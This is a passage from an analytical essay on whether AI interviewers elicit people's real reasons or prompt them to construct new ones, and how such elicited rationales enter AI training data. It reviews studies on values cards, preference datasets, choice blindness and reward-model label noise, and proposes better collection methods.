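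The best evidence that people have access to their reasons comes from a study by the economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland, which Geiecke and Jaravel describe. An AI interviewer asked people why they did or didn't invest in the stock market. Their answers helped predict their choices in a survey eight months later, which would be surprising if they had been making things up. But many of those who stayed out of the market believed that investing takes a lot of knowledge and experience. A person can report a belief like that accurately and still be wrong about whether it stopped her from investing. The interview may also have given some people a reason they later acted on.

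Three of Austin and colleagues' results point towards production, though each has another explanation. The most direct is that, among people who were neutral about tariffs, those who answered the single fixed question were more likely to say they didn't know enough to judge, while those interviewed by AI tended to take more definite positions. Some of the people interviewed may have had a leaning that they were too cautious to mention at first. But for many people, "I don't know enough" was probably the true answer.

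The order of the questions also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had rated the policy before the AI interview, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. Of the 41 reasons the researchers tracked, about nine differed reliably between the two orders, when chance alone would produce about two. The order shouldn't matter if people were reciting a fixed list of reasons, but it could if they already held all these reasons and the questions affected which ones they remembered.

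The third result is that ratings changed after the interviews. A person who only reported reasons she already had would have little reason to change her rating, although she might do so to correct a careless first answer.

Geiecke and Jaravel suggest that follow-up questions might help people to "refine and clarify their own thoughts". That benefits the person, but it also means that their answers are partly new thoughts. A more skilled AI interviewer wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because questions that help someone recall a half-forgotten reason probably also help them think of a new one.

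Researchers could learn more by adding an AI interview to the experiments in which people made 100 choices between homes. Afterward, half of the participants would answer a single fixed why-question, and the other half would have an AI interview with several follow-ups. Suppose the interviewed participants mention, on average, two more attributes than the others. If those extra attributes had clearly affected their choices, the interviewer helped them report more of their actual reasons. If the extra attributes had no more influence than ones picked at random from the list, the interviewer mostly got people to give reasons that sounded plausible.

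## Elicited reasons as training data

Suppose the interviewer questioning Anna is collecting data to train an AI system. If she came up with her fear of loneliness on the spot, it could shape what the system tells other people about honesty. The amount of harm depends on how the developers use her answer.

Developers have mostly asked people for choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each response, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Some projects now also ask people for their reasons. Developers can use a reason as text for a model to imitate, as a criterion for scoring responses, or as evidence of a value the model should follow.

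### How a rationale enters training

Of the ways to train a model on elicited reasons, imitation has the fewest requirements, because the reasons must be good justifying reasons but needn't be operative ones. The dataset *HelpSteer3* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains people's comments on the helpfulness of AI responses, and edits that other people made by following those comments. The researchers trained one model to write such comments and another to make such edits, so that together they can improve a draft. If a commenter says that a recipe leaves out the oven temperature, and it does, the comment is worth imitating even if she really disliked the recipe for its tone.

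For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Each of the dataset's 40,476 comparisons is labelled with the average of the three scores that agree most closely, so the justifications don't affect the label. The researchers removed the other scores as outliers, and removed the whole comparison if even the closest three were far apart. That makes sense for catching careless work on computer code. But if Anna preferred a blunt response because she values honesty, and the other annotators preferred a tactful one, the same rule could remove her score however good her reason was.

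*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, turned reasons into criteria for scoring responses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt, such as one asking whether a basic income would help the American economy. They then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Each criterion a response meets adds to its score the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 on average therefore adds 16 points, while one rated 8 by its author alone adds 8. Participants never saw one another's criteria, so a reason a participant came up with tended to count for less than one the researchers suggested. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the suggested criteria may have anchored people's answers.

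In a follow-up, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching its order for about three-quarters of the pairs. They predicted new participants' preferences about as well as those of the people who had supplied the criteria. So the criteria seem to describe what people generally like in a response, and may not explain why a particular person preferred one.

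Developers can also treat rationales as evidence of broader values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used the original participants' explanations to propose changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In one version of the process, a researcher read the data and proposed a change, and a model judged whether the explanations supported it, contradicted it or didn't bear on it. The participants had explained why they liked or disliked particular responses, so the researcher had to infer the general rule. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. A why-ladder would at least have asked them to generalize from their own reasons.

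### Values cards and the moral graph

An earlier study, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked them what ChatGPT should consider in its reply and put the result on a "values card", with a title and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants then approved the card's wording.

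The researchers define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and sees as part of living well, rather than as merely useful. A value in this sense is close to a foundational reason. When someone opens with a slogan, the chatbot can ask what she paid attention to at a time when she lived by the value, or what a person she admires paid attention to. It can also ask what good thing a rule is meant to make possible.

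Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a card guides a model better than a single word. They show three cards that could all go under "honesty": admitting how weak one's evidence is, preventing misunderstandings, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Anna's friends might not be able to say which of these she cares about. The researchers also argue that people find it hard to fake a value when they have to describe choices they based on it, and that many political conflicts disappear once people get past slogans. In their study, 97 percent of participants reached a card, and 89 percent felt the process represented them well.

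To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. Their judgements became the 100 links between 85 values in a "moral graph", which puts the values people considered wisest at the top. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they admit that a convincing story could sway people.

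One transcript in the paper shows how much a card can differ from the slogan a person starts with. A woman opened by saying that abortion is murder and that life is sacred to God. When asked for a personal story, she cited "Thou shalt not kill". After further questions, she described a time when she thought she was pregnant, how frightened she had been, and how the Bible guides her. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident, and she said yes. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card includes feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she hadn't mentioned, and leaves out killing and the sacredness of life.

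She replied "Yes exactly", but only for Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, but the cards actually went into a graph meant to guide a model for everyone. She agreed again, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. Her ban on killing may have been foundational. If so, the interview moved her away from it, as repeated why-questions can.

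The 97 percent figure shows that nearly everyone, including people who start with slogans, can finish the interview with a card. It can't show that the card describes a value they held beforehand, or one that has ever guided their choices. The chatbot kept asking until it could write a card, so a system that invented a plausible value for every participant could have reached 100 percent.

People's approval of the cards is better evidence, but they may approve too easily. When a new card closely matched an existing one, the system replaced it with the existing card, and 95 percent of participants felt the replacement represented them well. The matching may have been very good, but in Barari and colleagues' survey, people also accepted nearly every category a chatbot proposed, including many that human coders thought were wrong.

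Participants also chose which of several cards would be wise to apply to their request. They picked cards written for that request 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for other requests 38.3 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply widely. It could equally mean that the cards are so agreeable that people will endorse them for almost anything. A stricter test would be to show each person her own card beside one from a stranger who had opened with a similar slogan, and ask her to pick out her own.

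When the paper came out, the researchers had not yet tested a model trained on a moral graph. Later studies of AI-written value statements give more reason to be cautious about relying on people's approval of them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people messaged a chatbot for a month and then reviewed what an AI system had concluded about their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the system was only moderately accurate at predicting participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire. It overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

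Experts also have trouble agreeing on which values an interview expresses. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), six experts independently identified the main values in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. Their agreement was 0.389, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the language models in the study named security as a main value more often than the experts did. A value label therefore partly reflects whoever assigned it, even when the interview went well.

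### Dialogues that change the answer

Instead of reducing a conversation to a label, developers can give the whole conversation to a model. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, did this to build a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated farmer move around a grid of apples and rubbish, and judged whether it behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. The procedure had four steps:

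1. The person comments on a few varied examples of the farmer's behaviour.
2. A language model guesses which features she is judging by, and suggests others she could consider. She says whether each one matters to her, and can revise her comments if her idea of respect has changed.
3. The system finds an example that it is unsure how she would judge, and asks her about it.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and predicts how she would judge new examples.

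The predictions were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to get hurt. The predictions averaged 65 percent with the dialogue and 53 percent without it, though with so few people the true advantage could have been from 4 to 27 points.

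Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The dialogue may have made their labels easier to predict partly by giving them the standard that the model then used. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the car study only one of the nine participants revised her comments, and the advantage there was at least as large. Having some people label the examples before the dialogue would help settle the question.

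The car study also shows that reasons aren't always the best way to predict choices. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's decisions, without explanations, was right 79 percent of the time. It needed five times as many examples as the dialogue did, but people can label 30 examples in less time than the dialogue took.

### Justifying the response one rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used the swapped-photograph trick in the kind of work that produces training data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of each person's choices, the next page labeled the response they had rejected as their selection and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent.

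One participant had preferred a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". This was not typical, however. Language models sorted the justifications by content, with some manual checking:

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
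| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Details from the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

Of the specific justifications from people who missed a swap, 42 defended the swapped text and 69 fitted the original choice. These people were therefore more likely than not to be drawing on the response they had really preferred. Those 69 reasons may well have been genuine, but a developer would have recorded them with the wrong response.

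Wu sees the results as a challenge to the assumption that annotators' preferences are stable. The experiment shows that asking for a justification is a poor way to catch a mix-up in the records. It doesn't show that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, or even 9 percent, because the participants clicked on a response before the swap, and in an ordinary project that click would be the label. A more direct sign of unreliable labels is that the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when 50 percent would be expected by chance.

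The task was also very different from asking people about their values. The participants were judging short, unfamiliar texts that they had no personal stake in. Anna would be much more likely to object if she read on a page that she had chosen to lie to a friend.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested what happens when some training labels are wrong. The usual reward model turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one, using the same formula as for Ruth's choice between flats, with β = 1.

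Wu trained two reward models on 160,800 comparisons, then trained them again with a random share of the labels reversed. With 10 percent reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 2.5 points with 20 percent reversed and by 4.5 with 30 percent.

Accuracy holds up so well because it depends only on which response the reward model scores higher. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer response A to response B. After a random 10 percent of labels are reversed, the share in favour of A is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. The reward model should still score A higher, so its prediction counts as correct. But the gap between the scores that best fits the labels shrinks by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05, which accuracy doesn't measure.

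The loss can matter when developers later use the scores to choose or train responses. In Wu's models, the average gap halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger. With half the labels reversed, using the smaller model to pick the best of up to 64 responses was no better than picking at random, although the scores of the chosen responses kept rising. Companies typically use much larger reward models, which may tolerate more errors.

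This offers only limited reassurance about elicited reasons. The errors were simulated and affected only the choices, since the reward models received no rationales. They were also random, so they partly cancelled out. Errors from questioning are likely to lean in one direction. If an interviewer's manner leads a tenth of people to say mistakenly that they fear loneliness, no opposite errors offset their answers.

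### Five answers in a row

Each answer in a ladder is another chance for error. An answer is faithful if it reports a reason the person already had. If each of five answers is faithful with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all five are faithful is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent. With a probability of 0.8, it is 33 percent. The 0.9 and 0.8 are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often the answers in a ladder are faithful.

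Independence is also doubtful, and the result depends heavily on it:

| How the errors fall | Wholly faithful ladders at 0.9 per answer | Wholly faithful ladders at 0.8 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 33% |
| All in the same ladders | 90% | 80% |
| Never two in one ladder, if possible | 50% | 0% |

Real errors probably cluster, because each question builds on the last answer and some people know themselves better than others. Suppose an answer is faithful 95 percent of the time after a faithful one, but only 45 percent of the time after an unfaithful one. If the first answer has a 0.9 probability of being faithful, each later answer has the same overall probability, and 73 percent of ladders are entirely faithful (0.9 × 0.95<sup>4</sup>). But answers near the top may well be less faithful than those near the bottom, which would lower the figure.

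A developer who trains a model on separate answers doesn't need the whole ladder to be faithful. If each answer has a 0.9 chance of being faithful, a ladder of five contains 4.5 faithful answers on average, whether or not the errors are independent, so about 10 percent of the training data would be bad. But the claim that Anna is honest because she fears being alone requires every step in between, so its reliability depends on the chance that the whole ladder is faithful.

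### Predicting choices and recording what people endorse

A developer might use Anna's reasons to predict what she will do. A model that drafts her messages, for instance, should write what she would have written. If she constructed the link between honesty and loneliness during the interview, the model may wrongly predict that she will be less frank with the friend who is emigrating.

Another developer might want to record what Anna endorses after thinking about it, so that a model can give advice she would stand by. For that purpose, it does less harm if she forms her view during the interview. People who have never weighed honesty against kindness have to work out a view at some point, and an interview is a reasonable time to do it. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. That is a success if the aim is to record considered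 values, whether or not participants held them before the interview.

But even considered values can be unreliable. If Anna accepts a chatbot's inaccurate summary to be polite, she hasn't endorsed it on reflection. She may also be confabulating if she endorses the loneliness ladder only because she believes it explains her past behaviour. She might withdraw her endorsement if she learned that she had been just as frank with people she would never see again. And a view that she drops the following week is a weak basis for advising her, let alone anyone else.

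### Collecting rationales more carefully

Developers with either aim should record Anna's judgement before asking for reasons, as survey researchers do. Hitzig and colleagues had people rank responses before rating criteria. Austin and colleagues found that the order of questions in AI interviews affected which reasons people gave. Wu suggests that annotators should instead state their criteria before committing to a choice, but hasn't tested this. A project could do both by asking for a quick judgement, then criteria, then a second judgement. The first judgement would be more useful for predicting Anna's ordinary choices, and the second for recording her considered view.

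Developers should also keep every answer with the exact question that prompted it, and note who ended the ladder. Otherwise nobody can check whether Anna or the interviewer brought up loneliness. Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria and a condensed set with at most four per prompt. The condensed set predicted the group's rankings just as well, so summarising may lose little useful information when the aim is to predict a group's preferences. It is unclear whether anyone has compared models trained on full ladders with models trained only on the last answer.

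People need a way to say that they have no further reason. Wang and colleagues asked annotators for at least ten words, and Wu's website rejected justifications that were too short, which may partly explain why so many were generic. An interview could offer separate replies for "I value this for itself", "I can't put it into words" and "I'd like to stop", since each means something different to whoever uses the data. Some people would choose one to save effort. Developers could test whether these replies help by offering them to a random half of participants and checking which half's reasons better predict their later choices. None of the projects described here has tried this in a ladder.

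Researchers should vary the number of whys at random, for instance between one, three and five. If the interviewer decides when to stop, talkative people will tend to get more questions, making it hard to separate the effect of the extra questions from differences between the people who answer them. Researchers could then test whether the fourth and fifth answers improve predictions of what people choose. If they don't, researchers who only want to predict choices can stop at three. This also seems to be untested, although Austin and colleagues came close by comparing a single fixed question with an AI interview.

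Retesting has a longer record outside AI training, for example in Cash and Oppenheimer's work on choosing homes and Strandberg and colleagues' work on altered opinions. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 participants, but to rank new responses rather than to give their reasons again. Wu lists repeat testing as future work. To retest Anna, the interviewer could wait some weeks and ask why honesty matters to her before showing her the old ladder. Her answer would help show whether her earlier reason had lasted. The interviewer could then show her each step and ask whether she still agrees with it.
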